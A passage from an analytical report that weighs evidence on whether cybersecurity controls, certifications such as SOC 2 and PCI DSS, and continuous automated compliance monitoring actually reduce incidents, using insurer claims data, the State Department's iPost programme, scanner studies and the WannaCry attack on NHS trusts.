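A more basic problem is that the instrument is valid only if implementing the guidance affects incidents solely through the six controls. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, but a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or notice an odd payment request sooner. It also tends to have more of the other 14 measures. Firms with all six basic controls had 18 of the 20 measures on average, compared with 13 for the others. Some of the effect attributed to the six controls may therefore come from the other measures. When the researchers used the number of measures instead,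 going from 13 to 18 reduced the risk for similar firms from 81% to 58%, a much smaller fall.

Gandal and colleagues expect the opposite bias. Some firms may have implemented the guidance in response to an attack, which would hide part of the benefit. Both biases are plausible, and the survey can't show which is larger.

The survey's definition of an incident is also broad, including failed attacks that security staff had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study is the best evidence here that basic controls reduce incidents, but the incidents they prevent may be mostly minor.

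### Newer claims, and controls that nearly everyone has

By 2025, many of the controls in the 2023 ratios had become so common that having them did little to distinguish one company from another. In Marsh McLennan's updated research, 91% of organisations had *endpoint detection and response* (EDR), software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. That was up from 82% two years earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). The share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%.

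The new research therefore covers how organisations use their controls. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), hardening again ranked first. Each additional 25% of computers with EDR went with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If those steps compound, going from a quarter of computers to all of them would go with a 27% lower chance. Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication went with a 9% lower chance than the ordinary kind.

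Organisations that let EDR block attacks, instead of only reporting them, also had fewer breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, Adam Tyra, a security chief at the insurer At-Bay, says that most EDR tools can block an attack but many companies don't let them do it automatically.

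These are all correlations. A company that installs EDR on every laptop also knows how many laptops it has, which some other companies don't. Insurance Portal quotes the researchers as writing that the quality of implementation "may be as important as the presence of controls", and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

Much of the recent ransomware came through *virtual private networks* (VPNs), which let staff reach a company's internal systems remotely. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), attackers entered through a VPN in 73% of the ransomware claims in 2025 with a known entry point, up from 38% in 2023. No ransomware claim began with an email. The group Akira was behind more than 40% of the ransomware claims, and 86% of its attacks hit companies with a SonicWall device, a common brand of firewall and VPN.

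In an earlier release, *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), At-Bay reported that companies running their own VPN equipment were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Company size could explain much of this difference. Small companies are less likely to run their own VPN, and in At-Bay's 2026 figures, companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had about 4.5 times as many ransomware claims per company as those under $25 million. At-Bay doesn't mention any adjustment for size in the 2025 release.

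At-Bay also found that 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. Whether this counts against EDR depends on how many of At-Bay's other customers had one. If 60% of them did, the product made no difference to who became a victim. If 90% did, victims were much less likely than other customers to have it, and it probably helped.

All the victims that escaped encryption had people watching their EDR alerts around the clock. This probably helped, since two thirds of the attacks came at night or on a weekend. But At-Bay sells that service, and it doesn't say how many victims escaped or how many others had round-the-clock monitoring and lost their files anyway. It also reports that none of its monitoring customers filed an Akira claim. If Akira hit 3 in every 1,000 similar companies, and 300 companies had bought the service, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no claims even if the service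 had no effect.

It is also hard to tell from claims data whether security is improving overall. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the average claim at the insurer Coalition fell by 19% in 2025, to $116,000, which Coalition attributed partly to stronger security. At another insurer, At-Bay, the average claim rose to a record $221,000 in the same year. The number of claims rose at both insurers, but much of At-Bay's increase came from lawsuits. About a third of its liability claims concerned a California privacy law and tools that track website visitors, and such claims can arise without a hack.

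The type of claim also affects which control looks most useful. Fraudulent transfers and hacked business email made up 58% of claims in Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). At At-Bay, 52% of claims started with an email and cost $109,000 on average, while 24% started with remote access and cost $433,000. By these figures, remote access accounts for roughly half the total cost. Patching and hardening may therefore prevent much of the damage but do little about the most common incident, in which an employee pays a fake invoice.

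### What the certificates require

The next table compares the best-supported controls with three frameworks. The last column describes what compliance platforms usually test, though they differ. This can be whether a control exists, how it is configured, how much it covers or how fast people act.

| Control | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Cyber Essentials | Usual platform test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Look for changes that introduce weaknesses; the company defines its standard settings | Define and manage secure settings, if the company selects this control | Remove unneeded software and accounts, change default passwords, block unneeded connections | **Setting**, mainly in connected cloud services |
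| Fast patching | Find and address vulnerabilities; no fixed deadline | Assess and address vulnerabilities; no fixed deadline | Serious updates within 14 days | **Speed**, against the customer's own deadline |
| No unsupported software | No explicit ban | No explicit ban; part of managing vulnerabilities | Remove it, or isolate it from the internet | **Existence**, where the platform can read software versions |
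| Privileged access | Limit access to what each role needs | Restrict and manage administrator rights | Separate accounts for administrators' work | **Existence** of an access review; lists of administrators |
| Multi-factor authentication | Control logins; a second factor is one way to do so | Secure logins, with strength based on risk | Required for every cloud service that offers it | **Coverage** of connected accounts; sometimes the **setting** that enforces it |
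| EDR | Prevent or detect malicious software | Protect against malicious software | Anti-malware software or a list of approved programs; EDR not required | **Existence** on each registered computer |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Watch for unusual events and respond; hours not fixed | Log and monitor activity; hours not fixed | Not required | **Existence** of logs and alerts |

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 touch on almost every control in the table, but they mostly leave the details to the company. One company may promise to patch serious flaws within 7 days and another within 90, and both can get a clean report by keeping their promise. If the studies are right that speed and coverage separate safer companies from riskier ones, the details left to the company are the ones that matter most. A customer can find the patching deadline in the full SOC 2 report, but can't infer it just from knowing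 that the company has one.

Cyber Essentials is stricter on patching, unsupported software and second factors, three of the six measures in the Israeli study. A company can't pass with a 90-day patching deadline. One that always takes 14 days would meet the scheme's patching requirement but count as a "no" on Marsh McLennan's patching question, which sets the limit at seven. The scheme also doesn't require anyone to watch for intruders at night. A company fails automatically if its cloud services lack a second factor, but that rule doesn't cover a VPN device in its own office.

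Compliance platforms are best at checking settings and coverage on the systems they can read. They can also measure speed, though usually against a deadline the customer chose. They are weakest at checking how people respond, such as whether someone acts on an alert at 2 a.m. They may also miss a VPN device if nobody has connected it to the platform.

In its question on hardening, Marsh McLennan asks whether the organisation's tools "enforce and redeploy" settings, meaning they restore a setting when someone changes it. A compliance platform typically raises an alert and leaves the fix to an administrator. A company could therefore pass every configuration test on the day of its audit and still have to answer no to Marsh McLennan's question.

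One study, by Toftegaard, compared the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators with and without ISO/IEC 27001 certification and found mixed results, according to Gandal and colleagues. It did not look at whether certified operators had fewer incidents. The mixed results are roughly what we would expect from the table, since the standard is so flexible.

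## Does continuous automated checking reduce incidents?

An auditor may look at a control once a year, while a compliance platform can test it every hour. If controls often stop working between audits, frequent tests should find more of the failures before an attacker does. Insurers' data also show that companies that patch quickly have fewer claims, which suggests that speed matters.

The figures below measure savings, opinions, security scores or the response to a breach. None comes from the most direct test, which would compare incidents at companies that use Vanta, Drata or Secureframe with incidents at similar companies that don't. The most detailed figures come from US government programmes, not from the vendors' customers.

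### Hours saved and incidents prevented

A platform that replaces screenshots with automatic tests probably saves time, so vendors have good reason to advertise hours saved and faster audits, but those figures measure the work needed to get a certificate. A company that saves 300 hours a year may have fewer incidents if it uses the time for patching, but using it to build new product features does nothing for security.

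In 2009, John Streufert, the US State Department's security chief, said that continuous monitoring had cut the cost of certifying the department's systems by 62% and the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by 90% in a year (Route Fifty, 2009). A drop in vulnerabilities means fewer weaknesses that an attacker might use, but neither figure measures how often attackers got in.

Other figures measure opinions. Security Magazine's *94.2% of CISOs say CCM could improve compliance and security* (2025) describes a survey of around 200 security chiefs about continuous controls monitoring (CCM). RegScale, which sells CCM software, co-published the survey. A security chief can easily agree that a tool *could* improve security without having used one.

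IBM's yearly study of data breaches can't show whether automation prevents breaches, because it covers only organisations that had one (602 breaches in the 2026 edition). Among these organisations, those that used AI and automation in their security operations had cheaper breaches and responded faster, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. But security operations means detecting and stopping attacks, which is a different job from collecting evidence for auditors.

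### How much could faster tests help?

*Control drift* is the lapse of a working control, for example when an administrator adds a server but forgets to include it in the patching system. It can happen quickly. The State Department compared two full scans of its network, taken 15 days apart, and found 150 to 200 significant software changes a week. Federal rules at the time required a written security report only every three years, by which point the network would have changed about 24,000 times. These numbers come from the department's reply to *Information Security* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

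An invented example shows how much a faster test might be worth. Suppose controls lapse at random times during the year. A yearly audit then finds a lapse after 182.5 days on average, and a daily test finds it after half a day. If the repair takes 30 days, the lapse stays open for 212.5 days with the audit and 30.5 days with the daily test. Suppose also that, with only the audit, 25% of all incidents come through lapses in the controls that the software monitors. The fall in total incidents is

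$$0.25 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.5 + 30}{182.5 + 30}\right) \approx 21\%$$

In the earlier formula for compliance software, the 0.25 is *a*, and the bracket (about 0.86) takes the place of *d* × *f* × *w*. The result depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Days open, yearly audit | Days open, automated test | Fall in all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 212.5 | 30.5 | 21% |
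| Tests run every hour | 212.5 | 30.0 | 21% |
| Repair takes 150 days | 332.5 | 150.5 | 14% |
| Staff would find the lapse in 30 days anyway | 60 | 30.5 | 12% |
| Only 10% of incidents come through monitored controls | 212.5 | 30.5 | 9% |
| Staff would find the lapse in 30 days anyway, and repair takes 150 days | 180 | 150.5 | 4% |

Moving from yearly to daily testing provides almost all the benefit of more frequent testing. Moving from daily to hourly adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the repair time to 15 days adds nearly two points. A company that already tests daily should therefore focus much more on who fixes lapses than on how often it tests for them.

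The example assumes that risk builds up evenly for as long as a lapse stays open. That may be roughly true of a forgotten account, which an attacker might find at any time, but not of a flaw that criminals scan the whole internet for. If they find every such flaw within a week, a company that takes 30 days to repair one gets hacked with or without the daily test.

The estimate also assumes that the yearly audit catches every lapse, which makes the audit look more effective than it may be. If an auditor who works from samples catches only half of the lapses each year, the average lapse goes unnoticed for about 550 days, and the estimated reduction in incidents grows to 24%. Finally, the estimate assumes that repairs work and that attackers who are blocked from one way in don't use another. If they often do, the benefit would be smaller.

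Whether 150 days is a realistic repair time depends on the repair. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most organizations need six months or longer to roll out new security*, reports a Cisco survey of 8,000 security professionals in which most organisations needed at least six months to introduce a new control. Restoring an old control is usually a smaller job. An administrator can close a former employee's account in a minute, but replacing unsupported equipment may take as long as introducing a new control.

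### Grades for embassies

The State Department's programme is the best-documented example of continuous monitoring at a large organisation. Its software, iPost, scanned tens of thousands of Windows computers in embassies and offices worldwide for weaknesses such as missing updates, unsafe settings and old passwords. It assigned points to each weakness and graded each site from A+ to F on its average points per computer.

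State wanted its staff to fix the most dangerous flaws first. It took the standard severity score for each vulnerability, which runs from 0 to 10, and converted it:

$$\text{points} = \frac{\text{severity}^3}{100}$$

A flaw with severity 10 still counts for 10 points, but one with severity 8 counts for about 5 and one with severity 4 for only 0.64. Without the conversion, fixing two flaws of severity 4 would have improved a site's grade as much as fixing one of severity 8.

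Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, told a congressional subcommittee that risk scores had fallen by nearly 90% at overseas sites and 89% at domestic ones in the year to July 2009. The department later reported a total drop of 93% by July 2010.

The State Department's automated scoring led to at least some real security work. After hackers attacked Google and other companies in 2009, the department gave the relevant software update a special high priority in its scoring. Within six days, 85% of its computers had the update, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). That was fast for a department with about 94,200 machines to update across 24 time zones, and an audit every three years could not have produced the same result. About 14,000 machines still lacked the update.

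### Attacks rose while the scores fell

State also recorded 2,104 attacks in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first six months of 2010, so the monthly rate nearly tripled while measured risk fell by about 90%. The share that involved malicious software rose from 39% to 84%, which implies about six times as many such attacks per month. But Streufert testified in March 2010 that malicious code attacks had risen by only 47% since 2008, so the department may not have counted them consistently.

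These numbers don't show that iPost failed. State counted an attack whenever it opened a ticket after a report from an embassy or office, and staff who look at security data every day may report more. The count may also include attacks that did no harm. Hackers were probably targeting the department more often too. Attacks might have risen even faster without iPost, but there's no similar department without it to compare with.

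A security score can't be used in place of a count of incidents, since the two moved in opposite directions at the same organisation.

This may be partly because the score left out parts of the network. iPost covered only Windows computers, not firewalls, databases or the roughly 5,000 routers and switches. It also wouldn't have covered the VPN devices involved in much of the recent ransomware. GAO also found that State couldn't show how far the points reflected the threats the department itself faced.

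The scans often missed computers they were supposed to cover. The State Department planned to scan every Windows machine weekly. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7% had reached every machine at the site, while 28% had reached fewer than 40%. At ten of the sites, the scan reached no machines in at least one week.

Missed scans also did little to harm a site's grade. A machine received 5 points after 15 days without a scan and one more for each further week, so it took about seven weeks to receive as many points as a scanned machine with a single flaw of the highest severity. iPost eventually deleted an unscanned machine's old results and counted only the missed scans. In principle, a site could have improved its grade by keeping its worst computers out of the scanner's reach, but GAO didn't report that any site did this.

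GAO warned that a lower score doesn't always mean lower risk, because State also adjusted scores to be fair to its staff. For example, in March 2009 it moved 250 points from embassies to headquarters because a program that only headquarters could update included an outdated version of Java. The change sensibly made headquarters responsible for the fix, but it improved the embassies' scores without making their computers any less vulnerable.

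The department's later record is also mixed. In 2023, it had not yet introduced continuous monitoring throughout the department and had authorised only 44% of its nearly 500 systems, according to Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Gaps Plague US State Department, GAO Report Warns*. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports 23,689 pieces of hardware past the end of their supported life. Support for some operating systems had ended more than 13 years earlier, so they were already out of date when Congress heard about the 90% improvement.

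GAO wrote to State in 2026 that the department had since dealt with most of the recommendations about technical weaknesses. In the 2025 fiscal year, GAO also confirmed that State had put its continuous monitoring programme in place across the department. But as of June 2026, State hadn't given GAO enough evidence that it had plans to reduce the vulnerabilities it had already identified.

### A programme for the whole government

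iPost influenced the design of later federal monitoring. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security started Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which helps civilian agencies buy and install monitoring tools. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department, runs it. The tools list the devices and software on an agency's network and compare their settings with a benchmark. An agency dashboard displays the results, and a federal dashboard combines them across the government. GAO has estimated the cost at about $10 billion through 2031.

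GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that CDM has met its goal of reducing agencies' exposure to unsafe settings and known vulnerabilities. Its main evidence is that officials at 22 of 23 agencies said the programme had helped. Officials at 14 agencies said it had improved their response to incidents. The audit doesn't give the number of incidents, or even of vulnerabilities, before and after agencies adopted the tools.

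The officials know their networks well, so their opinion has some value. But CDM also gives them tools at reduced cost, and the Department of Homeland Security pays for the initial installation, so they could reasonably find the program helpful even if it prevented no attacks.

The same officials were less positive about the data. Twenty of the 23 agencies had problems with data quality or with combining data from different sources. Sixteen had problems with their hardware lists, such as devices listed twice, and errors in these lists also distort the share of devices that pass a test. Seven agencies had to correct CDM's data by hand before using it for their yearly security reports, and three of those said they had to do so every time.

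More than a decade after the programme began, 21 of the 23 agencies had not fully implemented the tools for network security and data protection.

If some agencies adopted a tool years before others, the slow roll-out could at least make a difference-in-differences study possible. Such a study would cost little compared with the $10 billion programme.

### Scans, deadlines and FedRAMP 20x

CISA also offers free scans of organisations' internet-facing systems. In 2021, it began setting deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The deadlines have a clear advantage over iPost's points, because every fix they require removes a flaw that attackers have already used.

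But the scans count vulnerabilities, and compliance with the deadlines measures how quickly agencies fix them. Both are evidence about *d* and *f* in the formula. Estimating the number of prevented incidents would require knowing how many agencies attackers would have compromised through each flaw. An agency might also meet the deadline for fixing a flaw after an attacker has already used it.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, began developing a process called 20x in 2025. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks that a provider can run repeatedly. This is close to what commercial compliance platforms do, so 20x could eventually provide very good evidence about them. FedRAMP would need to compare incidents at services approved under the old and new processes, because approval speed and the number of passed checks measure only efficiency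 and compliance. The providers that switch first probably have modern systems that are easy to check automatically, so a simple comparison would suffer from a selection effect.

GAO has also reviewed the security of agencies' cloud systems and warns that agencies without robust continuous monitoring may be slower to notice weaknesses and intruders. This is a sensible argument for monitoring, but it doesn't measure monitoring's effect.

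### Staff fix what earns points

One State Department official told GAO that he used his letter grade to decide what to work on. If it was below an A, he fixed the vulnerabilities listed in iPost; otherwise, he could turn to other things.

This is partly what a grade is for, since nobody has time to fix everything, but the standard can be too lenient. When State began grading, a site could get an A+ with an average of up to 40 points per computer, equal to four flaws of the highest severity on every machine. State said it had started with an easy standard because staff would have given up if everyone had failed. In early 2010, when too many sites had an A or a B, it began making the same grades three times harder to get. Compliance platforms usually let the customer set the standard, and the customer may have no reason to make it harder once the auditor is satisfied.

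Scores can also lead staff to neglect whatever the scores don't cover. In the example above, a daily test reduced total incidents by 21%, and 75% of incidents came through routes that the software didn't monitor. If staff neglected those routes to keep their scores high, and incidents through them rose by 10%, the total reduction would shrink to 14%. A rise of about 29% would cancel it.

It's hard to say how often this happens. Some officials told GAO that iPost had also led them to improve things it didn't score, such as security training, so a score can draw attention to other problems.

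### Alerts that nobody answers

The State Department was supposed to send a warning letter to any site that was graded C− or worse three months in a row. Between April 2009 and March 2010, 62 of 483 sites received one. GAO found six more that should have received a letter but didn't, and 33 that should have received further warnings after the first. GAO also found confusion about who was responsible for some sites, so it isn't clear that a letter would always have reached the right person.

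Of the 40 staff who answered GAO's survey, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week. But GAO had approached 73 sites, and staff who didn't use iPost may have been less likely to respond.

At private companies, managers may not want the findings fixed right away. Nearly all security chiefs have felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues in their company's code, especially near a business deadline, according to a Checkmarx report described in *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs* (Palmer, 2026). Checkmarx sells tools that find such issues, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Still, the finding fits the drift example. If the software finds a lapse on the first day but a manager postpones the repair until after a product launch, the company loses much of the benefit of daily testing.

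A platform can help reduce delays if it reports them to someone with the power to end them. iPost reported bad grades to ambassadors' staff, who could tell the local IT team to act. An alert that goes only to an overworked administrator probably achieves much less.

### What did 87% of security managers say?

Some people in the industry worry that automation makes certificates too easy to get. *UK cybersecurity managers doubt fast-track certification* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 87% of 251 British managers agreed that the speed of certification "affects its credibility". A TechRadar headline in June 2026 misreported this as *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*.

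That wording leaves out risk and doesn't specify whether speed raises or lowers credibility. Most of the managers probably meant that a very fast certificate is less credible, but someone who thinks a fast certificate shows that a company was already well organised could also have agreed. A certificate can also lose credibility with customers without any change in how often its holders get hacked.

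Sims's *Speed-focused compliance certification “undermines credibility”* notes that the survey was sponsored by IO, a compliance software company formerly called ISMS.online. The company's own page, *The compliance confidence gap*, calls the research independent and uses the phrase "influences credibility", which is milder than the "undermines credibility" in Sims's title. IO's chief executive used the results to warn against rushing to get certified, a message that suits the company's commercial interests because its competitors advertise speed.

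Other answers in the survey were more moderate. Only 31% of the managers chose continuous monitoring of controls as the best sign that a company's compliance is resilient, and 21% said certificates may partly reflect how well controls work at the time of the audit but can quickly become outdated. 45% said human expertise is still essential for judging whether automated suggestions are relevant and accurate, and 32% said it matters for challenging automated evidence.

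### When an AI agent collects the evidence

The managers' concern about automated evidence matters more now that AI agents collect and judge it. An agent can judge whether a contract, a screenshot or meeting minutes satisfy a control, while a fixed-rule test can only check a setting. If this lets the software test controls that have no simple setting, such as whether a contractor deletes customer data, it could raise *a*, the part of the formula that hourly testing can't change.

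An agent's mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, which makes the same mistake every time, so someone who notices it can correct it everywhere. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 pieces of evidence, 50 of which show a real lapse, and that it catches 90% of the lapses and wrongly flags 5% of the good evidence. Staff then receive about 93 alerts, about half of them false, and may start to ignore alerts. The agent also passes five real lapses. An auditor who rechecks 25 randomly chosen items from the 900 or so that passed has about a 13% chance of finding any of the five.

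The title of Kashyap (2026), *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?*, states the problem well. A second agent could check the first, but it may miss the same errors, particularly if both use the same model. For example, the first agent might take a genuine screenshot of a company's test system instead of its live system, and the second could accept it because it shows exactly the right settings.

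According to GAO, CISA planned to test an AI tool for CDM with one agency in early 2025, and several agencies hoped AI would help them predict threats. An AI agent would still depend on the data it receives. It might well be good at spotting that two entries in a hardware list are the same laptop, but it can't assess a server that isn't on the list unless someone also gives it the means to search the network for missing machines.

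## Why can an organisation pass an audit and still be insecure?

In September 2013, auditors certified that the American retailer Target complied with PCI DSS, the payment card standard. Two months later, Target suffered a massive data breach. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) cite the case in *Compliance Cautions* as evidence that attackers can get into a fully compliant organisation.

An insecure organisation can pass an audit even if nobody forges anything. The rules can be bad, the auditor can miss a fault, and an organisation that assesses itself can honestly believe it is more secure than it is. Companies also pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to look too hard.

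### What if a company follows every rule?

Stevens and colleagues looked for problems in three American standards. At least three security researchers read each standard line by line and asked what could go wrong at an organisation that did exactly what each line required and nothing more. They found 148 problems and showed 49 of them to four experts who work with the standards.

| Standard | Controls | Problems | High or extremely high risk | Experts' verdict on those they saw |
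|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075, for agencies that handle federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| PCI DSS 3.2, for payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| NERC CIP 007-6, for the electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

The experts saw 25 of the 28 most serious problems but few of the others, so the share they confirmed (73%) may not hold for all 148 problems. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped to write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine problems. The grid standard may be better, as the researchers also thought, or the expert may have judged it leniently.

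A few of the rules make security worse. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write the new ones down near their desks. The Internal Revenue Service had copied the chapter containing this rule from old guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST had since updated twice. About half of the tax standard's problems were in the copied chapter. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) found that outdated password expiry rules were also still common among the 135 American and Canadian colleges it studied.

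A subtler fault in PCI DSS was that assessors had to make some extra checks on wireless scanning and automated monitoring only at companies that used them. A company afraid of failing could avoid the checks by not having the tools. The researchers rated this a low risk.

Vague or incomplete rules made up 100 of the 148 problems, and harmful rules were much rarer. The tax standard told agencies to keep a list of their devices but not to compare it with the devices actually on the network, so an attacker's machine could end up on the list as a legitimate one. PCI DSS required companies to fix the weaknesses found in a test break-in, but gave no deadline. One assessor told the researchers that companies often put off such repairs, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

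These problems matter most at organisations that do only what the standard says. New York City's cyber security agency, which supplied two of the experts, has software that raises an alert whenever a new device joins its network, so the gap in the device list did not harm it. The researchers' count therefore exaggerates the danger at a well-run organisation. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, and an organisation with little interest in security may well treat them that way too.

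The study didn't cover SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. Both leave most details to the company, so they are less likely to impose a harmful rule but probably have more of the vagueness that caused most of the problems in the study.

### A shop with 35 flaws

Even a good rule doesn't help if the checker misses violations of it. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and ordered scans of it from six companies under PCI DSS, the payment card security standard. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the standard requires merchants to fix 26 of those. Whenever the shop failed a scan, the researchers fixed only the flaws they were told to fix and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

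All six scanners ended up certifying a shop that still had serious flaws:

| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper company used the other company's technology. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $250 scan left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one.

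The best scanner left seven flaws, all of which the rules require merchants to fix. Two of them, which all six scanners missed, let an attacker type commands for the shop's database into a login box, a well-known technique called SQL injection.

In other cases, the scanners found a flaw and passed the shop anyway. All six detected that the database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Four still issued the certificate while the database was open, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

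Six scanners and one artificial shop can't show how the whole industry performs, and some of the flaws are hard to find automatically. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general-purpose website scanners on seven flaws that the payment card scanners had missed. Two found one flaw each, and the other two found none. But a merchant who receives a certificate can't tell whether the shop has no SQL injection flaws or the scanner missed them.

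The researchers then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because the most common flaw, found at 63% of shops, was a missing check on program code loaded from other websites. Only 5% had a database open to the internet, and none had a database with the default password. The researchers also assumed, but could not confirm, that most of the shops had passed a scan.

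Scanners can't detect how a merchant stores card numbers or who has access to them, so merchants report this themselves in a questionnaire. The longest questionnaire has 340 questions, and by the researchers' count, a scanner could check the answers to 31 of them.

### Hospitals before WannaCry

The English health service relied on answers like these before its largest cyber attack. On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread around the world. It locked 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, out of some of their computers, and another 46 reported disruption. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that every infected organisation had Windows computers that lacked an update or were too old to get one. Microsoft had released the update for the most widely used version in March, and the health service's technology agency, NHS Digital, had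 twice asked trusts to install it.

Trusts assessed their own security each year with an official toolkit. Nobody tested whether their answers were true, according to *Man Proposes, Fraud Disposes* (Leary and Price, 2020). One of the statements was that "appropriate organisational and technical measures" protected personal data. A manager could believe this without knowing whether anyone had installed the March update.

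NHS Digital also offered voluntary inspections. By the day of the attack, it had inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed. It concluded that trusts had tended to overestimate their readiness, and attributed this to a lack of understanding, not neglect. The National Audit Office doesn't compare each trust's own answers with its inspection result, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

English local councils, by contrast, needed a yearly security test by an accredited outside company to use the government's shared network. Although councils were also connected to the health service's network, none reported a WannaCry infection. Leary and Price see the testing as the critical difference.

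They may be right, but hospitals, unlike councils, also have scanners and other medical machines that run old versions of Windows, which the hospitals can't update themselves. The councils' rules were also more specific about updates and obsolete equipment, so clearer rules may have helped as much as the tests did. Luck mattered too, because a researcher stopped WannaCry that same evening, and health officials think the worst-affected regions were hit earlier in the day.

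The inspections' pass-or-fail results also couldn't identify which trusts were most at risk, because every inspected trust failed. Perhaps all 236 trusts would have failed, but WannaCry locked only 14% of them out of their computers. In the year after the attack, the number of inspected trusts rose to 200, and still none passed. ITPro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment* reports that officials told Parliament the standard, Cyber Essentials Plus, was "a high bar". Scores are more useful than a pass or fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Trusts Fail Government Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the average score later reached 63%, up from an estimated 50% in 2017, although only one of 204 trusts had passed. If NHS Digital still has the scores from before May 2017, it could check whether the lowest-scoring trusts were the ones that WannaCry infected.

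The US Defense Department also lost confidence in self-assessment. It used to let contractors assess themselves against a list of 110 security requirements, but its inspectors found that some had not put required measures in place. It then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which adds outside assessments for many contractors.

### Who pays the auditor?

An outside assessor has less reason to overstate a company's security than the company itself does, but usually still has some. A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its own auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it disliked the audit.

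To prevent the most obvious abuses, the accounting profession forbids auditors to own shares in a client, manage the controls they will examine, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Firms that issue SOC 2 reports must also undergo *peer review*, normally every three years, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their past work. Peer review can catch an auditor who skipped steps, but the firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer. The reviewer also reads the auditor's files instead of retesting the client's systems, so it may not notice if the client gave the auditor misleading evidence.

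Privacy seals, an older kind of certificate that websites displayed in the 2000s, show what can happen when a certifier is too lenient. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, with other popular sites. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to sites with a new email address each time and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

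SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 sites without one. A seal is good news for a visitor only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here it was the other way round:

$$\frac{\text{share of untrustworthy sites with a seal}}{\text{share of trustworthy sites with a seal}} = \frac{50 / 13{,}198}{874 / 516{,}183} \approx 2.2$$

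If a certificate is easy to get, it may be most useful to firms that struggle to win trust in other ways. This would be the opposite of the selection effect in the earlier example, where careful firms were more likely to get certified.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding in a blog post, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had needed to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because a site that cuts its junk emails from 100 a week to 50 has improved but could still be worse than the average site that never applied. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as frequent emails, so some of these sites may have kept every promise they made to TRUSTe.

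Edelman's other evidence is harder to dismiss. TRUSTe had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Its membership also seems to have become less trustworthy. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge former members by their later behaviour.

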